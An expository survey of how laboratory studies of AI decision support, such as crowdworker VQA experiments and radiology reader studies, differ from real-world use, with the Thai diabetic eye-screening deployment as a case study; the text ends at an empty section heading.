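# Laboratory studies of AI decision support and how they differ from real-world use

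## What laboratory studies of AI decision support measure

AI decision support is software that gives a prediction, an answer or a warning to a person who then makes the final decision. For example, one program marks a suspicious patch on a mammogram, and a radiologist decides whether to call the woman back. Another estimates the chance that a defendant will miss a court date, and a judge decides on bail. The value of such a system therefore depends on what people do with its output as well as on how often the output is right.

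Researchers study that behaviour in two settings. In a laboratory study, people make decisions that affect no real case, whether in a university room, on a web page at home or from stored images in a hospital office. In a field study, people use the system in their ordinary work on real cases. Laboratory studies are cheaper and faster, and they let hundreds of people judge the same case, half with the AI and half without, which no clinic could arrange with a live patient.

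Laboratory studies differ from practice in several ways. The participants are often not the people who would use the system at work, and their decisions may affect nothing more than a small bonus. The studies also leave out most of the context, including the surrounding work and the information, time and tools available. The results sometimes carry over to real-world use, but checking this requires evidence from both settings about the same kind of system, which nobody has collected for most systems.

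### A typical experiment, step by step

In a study of lending decisions, for example, researchers recruit and pay a few hundred participants through a crowdwork site. The participants usually have no training in lending. Each one reads the instructions, perhaps practises on a few cases, and then sees the first loan applicant's income, debts and employment. The participant predicts whether the applicant repaid the loan. The screen then shows the AI's prediction, sometimes with a confidence score or a note on which facts weighed most. The participant keeps or changes the first answer and moves on to the next applicant. After a few dozen cases, the participant fills out a questionnaire about trust, confidence and mental effort. The researchers then compare the participants' answers with whether the borrowers actually repaid.

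Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how far people rely on AI advice, and 20 of them used this sequence of first judgement, advice, final judgement. Four, some of them within larger sets of experiments, showed the advice together with the case. Researchers need the first judgement to tell whether the advice changed anything. But making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's is known to make them think harder about the case, so it also changes the reliance being measured. A clinician whose software opens with the AI's result on the screen has made no such commitment.

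Scoring is harder than it sounds. For example, a hypothetical participant might judge 40 applicants with the help of an AI that judges 30 of them correctly.

| AI's prediction | Participant's first judgement | Cases | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 20 | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 7 |
| Wrong | Right | 6 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 0 |

Her accuracy rises from 26 out of 40 (65%) to 30 out of 40 (75%), which only matches the accuracy of the AI working alone. Her final answer agrees with the AI on 34 cases, an "agreement fraction" of 85%, and she changed her mind on 10, a "switch fraction" of 25%. Neither fraction measures whether she was right to agree or to switch. Researchers measure that with over-reliance, accepting the AI's output when it is wrong (7 out of 10 cases here), and under-reliance, rejecting it when it is right (3 out of 30).

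The over-reliance figure includes four cases, out of the seven, in which she had made the same mistake before seeing the AI's answer, so the AI is unlikely to have misled her in those. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that count only cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first. One is the share of wrong first answers that she corrected when the AI was right (7 of 10). The other is the share of right first answers that she kept when the AI was wrong (3 of 6). By these measures, she seems fairly good at taking good advice but no better than chance at rejecting bad advice. Ten of the 22 experiments used this approach and another ten used the older one, which makes their results hard to compare.

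Researchers use questionnaires to measure trust, which is an attitude, but they can observe reliance because it is behaviour. A person may distrust a system and still have to use it, or may trust it mainly because it tends to agree with them. Raees and Papangelis concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not show whether people rely on an AI in the right cases.

Some experiments replace the real decision with a proxy task. Participants commonly predict what the AI will answer, or whether it will be right. This tests whether an explanation helped them understand the model, but not whether they would have made a better decision.

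Medicine has its own form of laboratory study, the reader study, in which clinicians interpret stored medical images whose diagnoses are already on record. The participants are people who do this work in practice, but the image set is usually enriched, meaning that it has a much larger share of diseased cases than occurs in practice. Sets are enriched because a reader in ordinary screening would go through a great many healthy images to see a few diseased ones. The usual scores are sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that the reader or the AI flags, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that they leave unflagged.

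### Who takes part, and whose AI they use

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used lay users or crowd workers as subjects. The experiments averaged about 309 participants, but the number varied widely. By the reviewers' count, 45% of the studies set tasks unrelated to what their participants knew about, and half acknowledged a limitation of this kind.

These counts cover only peer-reviewed experiments that measured, from people's behaviour, whether reliance was appropriate. The reviewers selected them from 729 search results, and most came from conferences and journals on human-computer interaction. Reader studies with radiologists mostly appear elsewhere and use other measures, so it would be wrong to say that nine in ten laboratory studies of AI in general use laypeople. The description is fair for experiments on over-reliance, which are the source of much of the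 talk about people blindly following AI.

About a third of the experiments (7 of 22) had no working AI. The researchers wrote the "predictions" themselves, a method that interface designers call Wizard of Oz. This lets an experimenter choose exactly how often the AI is right and what kind of errors it makes, such as 70% accuracy with errors of one particular type. But real models fail in patterns that are hard to invent. If the fake errors are more obvious than real ones, participants will look better at catching errors than they would be in practice, and if the fake errors are more bizarre, participants may lose trust faster than they would with real ones.

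### Four ways in which tasks differ

*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys more than 100 papers, mainly from conferences held between 2018 and 2021. Participants' tasks ranged from predicting re-arrest to counting jellybeans in a photograph and choosing medicine for imaginary aliens. To help judge which findings might transfer between tasks, Lai and colleagues proposed comparing the tasks on four dimensions: risk, required expertise, subjectivity, and whether the AI is meant to emulate human judgment or discover patterns people may not know.

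Risk is what could go wrong if the decision is bad. It matters because, on one view that Lai and colleagues cite, trust exists only where a person is vulnerable. On that view, an experiment without stakes cannot study trust. They classify law, medicine, finance and education as mostly high-risk, and most of the experiments are in those fields. But the classification is based on topic, so it can include experiments in which nobody is at risk. For example, when an online participant uses an old dataset to predict whether a defendant will be re-arrested, the prediction poses no risk to the participant or to the defendant, whose case closed years ago.

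The tasks require anything from no expertise (the aliens) to years of specialist training (grading a tumour). Experts seldom took part, even when the task called for them. This probably raises measured reliance, since people who lack expertise in a task tend to rely more on AI advice, especially as the task gets harder. Lai and colleagues add that expertise in AI is distinct from expertise in the domain. For example, an excellent pathologist may not know what a confidence score of 0.8 means.

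A task is subjective if it has no correct answer. Records show whether a borrower repaid a loan, but whether a song recommendation was good depends on the listener, and whether a comment is "toxic" depends a good deal on the reader. Most of the experiments use questions that have a correct answer, partly because accuracy makes sense as a score only for those.

The last dimension is whether the task is one of emulation or discovery. It is the least familiar dimension and perhaps the most important for understanding the gap between laboratory and practice. In an emulation task, the correct answers come from human judgement. People can name the animal in a photograph, for example, and engineers build a model to copy that ability, so human performance is the upper limit. The correct answers in a discovery task come from events outside human judgement, such as whether a biopsy finds cancer or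 a defendant is arrested again. People can be very bad at discovery tasks, and in some experiments they did little better than chance at spotting deceptive hotel reviews. A model may find patterns in such tasks that no person had noticed.

Whether people can check an AI's answer themselves affects what a study of over-reliance measures. If an AI labels a picture of a train "horse", anyone who looks will see the mistake. But if it gives a defendant a 60% chance of re-arrest, looking harder at the file does not reveal whether that estimate reflects a real pattern or an accident of the data. Experiments on the first kind of task, known as emulation tasks, mostly measure attention. Lai and colleagues suggest that better human performance on these tasks may just mean that crowdworkers made fewer careless mistakes.

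Medical tasks can be either emulation or discovery. Lai and colleagues classify checking a heart rate against a published standard as emulation. Identifying prostate cancer on a scan is discovery, because the answer depends on tissue that the doctor cannot see directly.

### The criticism: convenient data and missing context

According to Lai and colleagues, researchers choose tasks mostly because datasets for them are available. After the news organisation ProPublica published its 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, a dataset of defendants came into wide use, and predicting re-arrest became a standard experiment. Hiring gets far less attention, despite public worry about AI in recruitment, because good datasets are scarce. Several experiments ask participants to guess whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year because a popular machine-learning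 dataset contains that question. Probably few people, if any, make this decision as part of their job, and Lai and colleagues point out that the threshold is out of date and somewhat arbitrary.

This led them to a broader worry that study designs "(subjects, consequence, context)" may not match the reality of the high-stakes fields they are meant to inform. Their example was visual question answering (VQA), in which a system answers a written question about an image, such as what colour a bus is. They wrote that experiments on tasks like this "can be quite different from real-world imaging related tasks", such as medical diagnosis. Medical VQA, which uses scans or slides, is a separate research field, but the experiments they had in mind used everyday photographs. They likened the mismatch to the gap between "the recent burst of COVID-related machine learning papers and clinical practices",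 a reference to a review of models for diagnosing COVID from chest images.

This example is not typical. Only a handful of the surveyed experiments used emulation tasks; Lai and colleagues cite three. Most researchers had already moved to discovery tasks, where people stand to gain more from an AI's help. VQA shows the problem most clearly because it has the wrong participants, no stakes and a question anyone can answer by looking. An experiment on re-arrest shares the first two faults but not the third.

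The warning was also a hypothesis, because Lai and colleagues surveyed how researchers design experiments and did not compare laboratory results with results from real-world use. The phrase "can be quite different" does not specify the size or direction of the difference.

Nearly all the experiments in the survey by Lai and colleagues consist of isolated trials, in which a participant sees a case and a prediction, makes a decision, and moves on to the next case. Someone who uses a system at work first gets some training on it, then uses it hundreds of times, learns how it tends to behave, and fits it around deadlines and other duties. Researchers have done a great deal of work on explaining single predictions and much less on helping people understand a system as a whole, and Lai and colleagues thought the narrow format of the experiments had contributed to this imbalance. They called for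 field studies and for studies that follow people over time.

### External validity

This problem is generally called external validity, which is how far a finding holds for people, tasks and settings other than those studied. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines for experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without AI. It follows a standard textbook on experiments in defining external validity as whether a causal relationship holds over variations in "persons, settings, treatments, and outcomes".

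That list is a little wider than "subjects, consequence, context". Persons are the subjects, and settings cover both the context and the consequences of the decision. Treatments add the AI itself, which in the laboratory may be a simulation or a version that its maker has replaced by the time the study is published. Outcomes add the measure. An experiment may show that readers flag more tumours, while a hospital wants to know whether fewer patients die.

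The threats listed in the guidelines include convenience samples, short tasks that do not reflect real work, and deployment conditions very different from those of the study. The recommended remedy is for researchers to state the population, task, organisation and AI system for which they expect a result to hold, and for readers to treat a single study as evidence about that one combination.

Laboratory studies are still useful because they can have high internal validity, which is hard to combine with external validity. Internal validity is the confidence that the AI caused the difference between two groups. An experimenter who controls what participants see on screen can be fairly sure of this. In a workplace, staff in the comparison group may quietly use an AI of their own, or the vendor may update the system halfway through the study. Researchers can try to get some of both kinds of validity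 with a pragmatic trial, which assigns people or clinics at random but runs under ordinary working conditions, with few demands on how staff use the system. Such trials are slow and expensive, so most systems have a long record of laboratory results before their first pragmatic trial is finished.

### An example: eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes if nobody catches it early. Thailand has about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, half of them in Bangkok. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of Google's model for grading retinal photographs on stored images from the national screening programme. The model identified 97% of cases that warranted referral, while the programme's graders identified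 74%. Specificity was similar, at 96% for the model and 98% for the graders.

This study tested a model against people, and nobody used the model to make decisions. The correct answers came largely from graders and specialists looking at the same photographs, so by Lai and colleagues' definition the test leaned towards emulation, despite its medical content. The images and graders were real, but the test did not take place in a clinic. The researchers excluded 4,595 of the 29,943 images (about 15%) because their quality was too poor for the model, the human grader or both to grade, and said that this may have inflated the model's performance.

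Clinics cannot exclude patients. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that were using AI to assess photographs of patients' eyes. Previously, nurses sent the photographs to a specialist, and results could take up to ten weeks. The AI could in principle produce a result in under ten minutes. But its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image below a quality threshold, and nurses often worked quickly in poorly lit rooms. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an April 2020 article in MIT Technology Review.

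When the system rejected an image, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was a serious problem because most of the country's patients with diabetes live 100 km or more from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually work. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected a picture in which they could see no sign of disease, and some lost time retaking or editing it. Clinics also had to upload the images to a remote server over slow connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

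Part of this was easy to fix. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that the team left the model unchanged but revised the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel. Okolo (2020), in *AI in the "Real World"*, argues that the developers should have learned how the clinics worked before deploying the system, which seems right. Okolo also describes the episode as a failure of the AI system, which is harder to reconcile with what happened next.

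Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites, with retina specialists checking every image as a safeguard. For disease that threatens sight, the system's sensitivity was 91.4%, against 84.8% for the specialists, and specificity was about 95% for both. The earlier 97% sensitivity is not directly comparable because it was for a broader category that included moderate disease. The nearest match in the stored-image test, severe disease or swelling at the centre of the retina, had a sensitivity of 93.6%. This comparison is still rough, because one study scored images and the other scored patients, but the stored-image test seems to have given a roughly correct estimate of how well the system detects disease, which is what it was designed to measure.

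It had not covered the steps around the grading. The clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, including those with ungradable images or poor eyesight as well as those with signs of disease. A 2026 review article in *Retinal Physician*, a magazine for eye specialists, puts the share of rejected images in this study at between 8% and 39%. The problem also occurs outside Thailand. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a sample of patients from 45 Indian sites where the system was in regular use. Sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0%, but about 13% of the patients had no gradable photograph.

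Accuracy does not show whether patients are better off. Yuan and Lee (2022), commenting on the Thai results in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, called the supposed advantages for care "implied but unproven". One such advantage is that more patients might follow through on a referral when they hear the result on the spot. Yuan and Lee also noted that finding more disease does little good where no specialist has the capacity to treat it.

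Some evidence on the first point has since come from a different group of patients. In a randomised trial that the *Retinal Physician* article describes, every young person with diabetes who was offered AI screening at the point of care completed the eye examination, compared with 22% of those who got a standard referral to an eye-care provider. Saving patients a trip probably helped the system here, whereas in Thailand they had to travel when it rejected a photograph. A test on stored images could not have detected either effect.

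## Visual question answering experiments with online participants

Lai and colleagues suspected that some experiments on people use visual question answering (VQA), which they contrasted with medical imaging, because datasets for it already exist. Most of the pictures and questions in the experiments below come from the dataset introduced in *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) or from its later versions.

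### How researchers built the datasets

The 204,721 photographs came from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site, wrote three questions about each one. Their instructions were to "stump this smart robot" with a question that any person could easily answer by looking at the picture. Ten other workers then answered each question in a word or short phrase.

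Those ten answers became the answer key. A model's answer scores

accuracy = min(n / 3, 1)

where n is the number of workers who gave the same answer. An answer that three or more of the ten gave gets full marks, so a question can have two or even three correct answers.

One published example in the VQA dataset is "Does this person have 20/20 vision?" An optician would test the person's eyes, but in the dataset the correct answer is whatever enough workers guessed from the photograph. This makes VQA an emulation task.

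The questions are also easy for people. Workers scored 83.3% against one another's answers, and 95.8% on yes/no questions. Other workers estimated that someone would have to be about nine years old, on average, to answer. Workers thought only 5.5% of the questions needed an adult.

Many questions can be answered without the picture, because common knowledge is often enough (bananas, for example, are usually yellow) and the answer to a yes/no question is more often "yes". People who saw only the question got 40.8% right, and a model given only the question got about half right. The best model given both the picture and the question scored 58.2%.

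Models have improved a great deal since 2015. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models with people on 960 questions from ten VQA benchmarks, each with two possible answers. People got 66.9% right when they saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and the question afterwards, and 81.0% right when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Thirteen models beat the first score and six beat the second. The display may explain part of the models' lead, since many of the questions that people missed were about small details in large images, and they could not zoom in. Still, researchers can no longer assume that human performance is the upper limit on these tasks.

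The best-known experiments on people used models built between 2016 and 2023, which were much weaker than current ones. A model that is often wrong is useful in an experiment because participants need to see many failures, but the results describe how people deal with that kind of model.

### Predicting what a model will do

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) tested whether people could learn a model's strengths and weaknesses. They showed each of 280 Mechanical Turk workers 100 photographs, all with the same question, such as "Is it raining?" or "What room is this?" Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly. Others predicted its exact answer, out of the thousand it could give. The first 50 photographs were for training, and some workers were told after each one whether their prediction was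 right. The last 50 were the test, and no one got feedback on them.

The model was right about 58% of the time, so a worker who always predicted success would have scored 58.3%. Workers without feedback scored 62.7%, and feedback added 13.09 percentage points. Feedback had a larger effect on guessing the model's exact answer, raising accuracy from 21.27% to 51.11%. Always guessing the model's most common answer to each question would have scored 31.4%. Untrained workers scored below that because they did not know how the model tended to answer, but after 50 examples they scored well above it.

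Some of what workers learned about the model was rather crude. It tended to answer "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the photograph showed, it counted people badly, and it answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" instead of a clock time. For the exact-answer task, the researchers had also paired questions with photographs at random, so a worker might have to guess what colour the model would give for an umbrella that was not there.

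The researchers then tested three kinds of explanation. The first was a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, without the answers themselves. The second shaded the parts of the picture and the words of the question that the model weighted most. The third was a heat map that a separate technique, Grad-CAM, computed from the model's internal workings. None of them made a statistically significant difference to either task, whether or not workers had feedback. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they noticed that it was easy to see patterns in the explanations that were not really there.

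In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) got a more favourable result from a similar task. They split 90 participants into six groups of 15, and each participant did as many trials as they could in an hour, for a total of 10,513. In each trial, the participant saw a photograph and a question, predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and then saw the right answer next to the model's top five. One group never saw explanations, and the others saw them in alternate blocks of five trials. These explanations were richer than the earlier ones, and included short sentences and outlines of the objects the model weighted most heavily. Several used labels that people had attached to the photographs, so part of their content did not come from the model.

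Participants predicted more accurately in every group that had explanations, but the improvement was statistically significant only when the model was wrong (p < 0.0001, compared with p = 0.061 when it was right). Even the first p-value probably overstates the certainty, because a chi-squared test normally treats every trial as independent, and 15 people produced all 4,124 trials in the control group. A few people who were unusually good or bad at predicting could have changed the average considerably.

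When the model was wrong, participants who rated an explanation as more helpful made worse predictions, so an explanation could feel most useful when it was misleading. One group could also redraw the model's attention map by hand and watch its answer change. This group was more confident in its first predictions than the other groups with explanations, but less accurate. Participants had no joint task to do with the AI, so the experiment does not support Alipour and colleagues' conclusion that explanations are effective in tasks where people and AI work together.

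### Rating a system that could not see colour

Unlike those two experiments, which relied on the model's existing weaknesses, *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) created one on purpose. The researchers gave VQA systems pictures in colour and in grayscale, and selected questions that a system answered correctly in colour but wrongly in grayscale. The 160 participants always saw the colour version and did not know that the systems had been given some pictures in grayscale. Half of the participants saw only the system's answers, and the other half also saw a written explanation for each answer.

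Participants rated each of 32 answers on several five-point scales, including whether the system could recognise colours, shapes and materials and how competent it was overall. The researchers expected the system's explanations for its answers to reveal when it could not see colour, which would lower the colour rating but not the others.

Explanations raised every rating. On the grayscale items, the average rating for recognising colours rose from about 1.7 without explanations to about 2.2 with them, and the ratings for shapes, materials and overall competence also rose. This may be because the explanations made the systems seem able to see colour. Asked what season a picture showed, one system answered "fall" because "the trees are green and the grass is dry". It had received no colour information, but its explanation sounded plausible because trees are usually green.

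"Illusion" is a strong word for this result, because a rating of 2.2 still means most participants disagreed that the system could recognise colours. They could see that its answers were wrong. They had little chance to work out what any one system could do, because each participant rated a mixture of answers from several systems, some with colour and some without. The experiment shows that fluent explanations made systems that answered wrongly seem somewhat more competent, but it is weaker evidence about what people would believe after using one system for a month.

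### Predicting an answer and deciding with its help

| Experiment | Who took part | Pay | Cost of a mistake | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | 280 Mechanical Turk workers | $3, plus a bonus averaging $0.44 | About a cent of the bonus | Whether the model would be right, or what it would answer |
| Alipour and colleagues | 90 people, recruitment not reported | Not reported | None reported | Whether the model would be right |
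| Sieker and colleagues | 160 people from Prolific, a crowdwork site, all native English speakers with normal colour vision | £9 an hour | Nothing | How to rate the answer and the system's abilities |

Participants in these experiments never used an AI's answer to make a decision. They could see the photograph, so they knew whether it was raining, and in the first two experiments they did not know what the model would say. A doctor using a decision aid, by contrast, sees the AI's answer but does not know the patient's condition.

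Predicting a system's answers and using the system well are different skills. Most people cannot predict what a calculator will give for 387 times 46, but they are right to rely on it. A worker who has learned that a model always answers "no" to questions about rain can predict those answers perfectly, but they contain no information about the weather. Knowing this would be useful to someone deciding whether to trust the model if they acted on it, which the experiments did not test.

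There is some reason to doubt that people who predict a model better also achieve more with it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered questions themselves while seeing a model's suggestions. On a subset of low-confidence questions, participants adopted the suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The suggestions raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model had got right and made no significant difference on the others. A prediction task cannot produce such figures because participants have no suggestions to adopt. Chandrasekaran and colleagues were clear about this gap and left the question to future work.

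### Why researchers use such tasks

These experiments are still worth running. The 280 Mechanical Turk workers made 28,000 predictions for about $960 in pay. Their tasks took 10 to 25 minutes on average and required no training beyond the practice round. Any sighted adult can judge whether an answer about a photograph is right, so researchers can recruit enough people to compare several kinds of explanation in one experiment.

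The better argument for using VQA is experimental control. Sieker and colleagues chose it because it is simple for people but involves distinct abilities, such as recognising colours and shapes. They could remove one of these abilities and know what had caused the errors. This would be much harder with a chest scan, because a model may miss a tumour for many reasons that nobody can separate, and a participant without medical training could not tell that it had missed anything.

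An easy task can also make a negative result more convincing. If explanations do not help people notice that a system is colour-blind, they seem unlikely to reveal a subtler fault in a harder task. The workers in the 2018 experiment must have been paying attention, even though they earned only a cent for each correct prediction, because they learned a lot from feedback at the same rates of pay. The explanations they saw probably contained little that they could use. An expert might get more out of the same heat map, but only an experiment with experts could show that.

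Explanations sometimes do help. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) tested a system that answers questions about documents and draws a rectangle around the place where it found the answer. Participants reliably told correct answers from incorrect ones, and could often recover the right answer from the visual explanation alone. This makes sense because the rectangle shows people where to look, and they can then read the text themselves. Participants also said they would double-check answers even when the evidence looked strong, but nobody observed them doing so.

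### Questions from people who cannot see the picture

Some VQA users have something at stake in the answer. For years, blind people have photographed things around them and asked what they are. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents a dataset built from the records of VizWiz, a phone app that had passed such questions to sighted people since 2011. The dataset contains about 31,000 photographs, each with a question that the user spoke aloud because they wanted to know the answer. In the 14 earlier VQA datasets that the paper compares it with, crowd workers, laboratory staff or computer programs had made up all the questions.

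Their most common question is "What is this?" Others concern the expiry date on a package, the temperature setting of an oven or the type of pills in a container. Some recordings start late or run on, which produced the question "oven set to thanks?" The photographs are often blurred, dark or badly framed because the photographers could not check them. When the researchers collected ten new answers to each question from crowd workers, they found that 28.6% of the questions could not be answered from the photograph. The earlier datasets were mostly built on the assumption that every question had an answer.

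Three leading models trained on the standard dataset scored about 14% on VizWiz, compared with 75% for people. Limited vocabulary was a large part of the problem. The models could only choose from the 3,000 most common answers in the standard dataset, which included only 824 of the 3,000 most common VizWiz answers. The same kinds of model scored about 47% after training on VizWiz. These scores are as dated as those from 2015, but they show that benchmark results could be a poor guide to performance for real users, even when the task had the same name.

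Even VizWiz leaves out some of the most serious questions. To protect people's privacy, the researchers removed photographs showing, among other things, prescriptions, financial statements and addressed mail, which a blind person might particularly need to have read correctly.

VizWiz is still an emulation task, but its blind users cannot check an answer by looking at the photograph. They may not notice a mistake that any sighted participant would catch at once, such as the wrong colour for a shirt. How easily people catch an AI's errors therefore depends on the person as well as the type of task, and experiments in which everyone can see the photograph do not capture this difference between people.

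In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) hid the picture from participants, who were recruited through Prolific. Participants read a question, a vision-language model's answer and its explanation, and judged whether the answer was right. They received $2 plus a bonus for good performance. Some also saw a quality score, which combined how many of the explanation's details a second model could confirm in the picture with how well the explanation ruled out other answers. On a benchmark of general-knowledge questions about photographs, the score raised participants' accuracy by 11.1 points and cut the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points.

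He and colleagues report similar trends for questions from VizWiz, but the score distinguished correct from wrong answers less well there. On the benchmark, correct answers scored 0.30 higher than wrong ones on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. On VizWiz the gap was 0.06, and for one of the three models wrong answers scored slightly higher than correct ones. The researchers attribute this mainly to a strict answer key that counted some valid answers as wrong.

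The participants were sighted American graduates who could not see one particular picture, which is different from being blind. They could not feel or smell the object or ask anyone nearby, and they did not need the answer. A workshop described in *Trust in Vision-Language Models* (2025) used a similar substitute for blindness, in which participants worked on visual tasks with an AI model and a blindfolded partner. He and colleagues call for extensive testing with blind and low-vision people.

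Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, studied blind and low-vision users directly. Twenty participants used an app based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in their daily lives for two weeks and recorded 551 uses. The app first described a photograph and then answered questions about it. Its descriptions averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, compared with 1.96 for an older type of model in an earlier study by some of the same researchers. But it answered 22.2% of follow-up questions incorrectly and declined to answer another 10.8%.

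Participants still rated the app as trustworthy, at 3.76 out of 5. They used it to identify medicines, confirm doses and check food for allergens. Mistakes such as a wrong cooking time, or a dose of 200 mg where the label said 100 mg, were often hard to notice. Of the answers about text and graphics, 34.6% contained at least one error. Newer models may well do better, so these rates are a poor guide to current apps. The participants were also experienced users who knew that researchers would read their conversations, and beginners might check the answers less.

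Benchmarks leave out another difficulty because their questions are always complete. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), a study of people who use the app Be My AI, found that the app often could not work out from a first request what the user wanted to know, so users had to direct it to the relevant detail. Earlier research cited by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found that some blind people check an AI's answers with their other senses or ask a sighted person, which online experiments do not let participants do. Touch can distinguish a tin from a jar, but not 100 mg from 200 mg on a printed label.

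## What radiology datasets ask and what clinicians need

A doctor who orders a scan is in a similar position to the blind users of VizWiz, because she needs an answer about a particular patient and often cannot read it from the scan herself. Hospitals already have a way of answering such questions, and researchers developed medical VQA partly to help with that work. It therefore matters how closely the questions in its datasets resemble hers.

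### One chest X-ray, from request to follow-up

Suppose a family doctor sees a 67-year-old smoker who has had a cough for six weeks. The doctor requests a chest X-ray and writes the reason on the form. *Multimodal Healthcare AI* (Yildirim, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes what usually happens next. A radiographer takes the images, and a coordinator assigns them to a radiologist according to urgency. The radiologist reads the doctor's question, examines the images and dictates a report. Its findings section describes what is visible, such as a nodule in the right lung. Its impression section gives the likely causes and may suggest another test, such as a CT scan. The doctor reads the report, contacts the radiologist if anything is unclear, and decides what to do.

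Radiologists use more than one image. If the patient had an X-ray two years ago, the most important question may be whether a nodule seen now was already there. A radiologist on Yildirim's team described nodules that seem unchanged since the last scan but have grown by 5 mm in two years. Often there is also a side view, because the heart can hide a nodule in the front view.

One radiologist told Yildirim and colleagues that he could read an X-ray in ten seconds, although CT and MRI scans take 10 to 20 minutes. Even so, reports can take days to arrive because so many images are waiting. *Medical Visual Question Answering* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding that radiologists also answer an average of 27 phone calls a day from doctors and patients. One of the original arguments for medical VQA was that software might be able to answer some of those calls. A doctor on Yildirim's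 team said that callers ask, for example, where the abnormality is, whether it is normal, and what further imaging to order.

### What the datasets ask about the same image

Researchers have published about ten datasets of radiology questions since 2018. The table shows six of them, with figures and sample questions collected by Lin and colleagues and by Mishra, Silpasuwanchai and colleagues in *Barriers in Integrating Medical Visual Question Answering into Radiology Workflows* (2025).

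| Dataset | Images | Question-answer pairs | Who or what wrote the questions | Sample question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (2018) | 315 | 3,515 | Clinicians | What is the organ system? |
| RadVisDial (2019), larger version | 91,060 | 455,300 | Software, using radiology reports | Airspace opacity? |
| SLAKE (2021) | 642 | 14,000 | Doctors, partly from a list of set questions | Does the image contain left lung? |
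| OVQA (2022) | 2,001 | 19,020 | Software, with checks by clinicians | What imaging modality is seen here? |
| Medical-Diff-VQA (2023) | 164,324 | 700,703 | Software, with checks by clinicians | What abnormalities are seen in the image? |
| MIMIC-CXR-VQA (2023) | 142,797 | 377,391 | Software | Please specify the patient's gender. |

The radiologist would know the answers to four of these six questions before opening the smoker's X-ray. The request form gives the patient's sex and the type of scan, and a radiologist already knows that a chest X-ray contains a lung. Another SLAKE question asks for the function of the rightmost organ in the picture, and the correct answer is "Breathe".

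Mishra and colleagues reviewed 68 peer-reviewed studies of medical VQA in radiology and concluded that nearly 60% of the question-answer pairs are non-diagnostic. They use this term for questions about things like the type of scan, the plane of the image, or the size and colour of an organ, which help describe an image but do not contribute directly to a diagnosis.

The 60% is probably not a share of all the pairs, and an average across datasets or question types would fit the figure better. The datasets in the review contain about 1.6 million pairs. Of these, 455,300 come from the larger version of RadVisDial, whose questions are all about abnormalities. Another 700,703 come from Medical-Diff-VQA, and the reviewers classify most of its question types as diagnostic.

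The classification is also inconsistent. "Are there any fractures?" counts as non-diagnostic in OVQA, while "Fracture?" counts as diagnostic in RadVisDial. A question in MIMIC-CXR-VQA about whether the heart is wider than half the chest counts as non-diagnostic, although this is a standard sign of an enlarged heart. Doctors in the study by Yildirim and colleagues wanted software to make that measurement because they currently do it by hand. The datasets do contain many trivial questions, but 60% is only a rough estimate of their share.

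This is partly because experts who can write medical questions cost far more than the online workers who write everyday VQA questions. Most of the larger datasets therefore use software to turn captions, labels or reports into questions. For example, the software can easily produce a question about the type of scan from a caption that names it.

But clinicians also wrote trivial questions themselves. For VQA-RAD, clinicians looked at images and wrote questions about them, both freely and from templates. They had no patient in front of them and nothing they needed to find out, and some asked which organ system was shown. VQA-Med-2019 then used patterns from these questions to produce more than 15,000 question-answer pairs about modality, plane, organ system and abnormality. In Lai and colleagues' terms, VQA-RAD had the right subjects but lacked the consequences and context that would have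 led them to ask useful questions.

The answer keys are similarly limited. In the larger version of RadVisDial, software took each answer from the radiologist's report, and the only options were yes, no, maybe and not mentioned. Diagnosing the smoker is a discovery task, but taking the answers from reports makes it an emulation task, in which a model could get full marks by matching the reports, including the radiologist's mistakes.

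### Small images, single views and fixed answers

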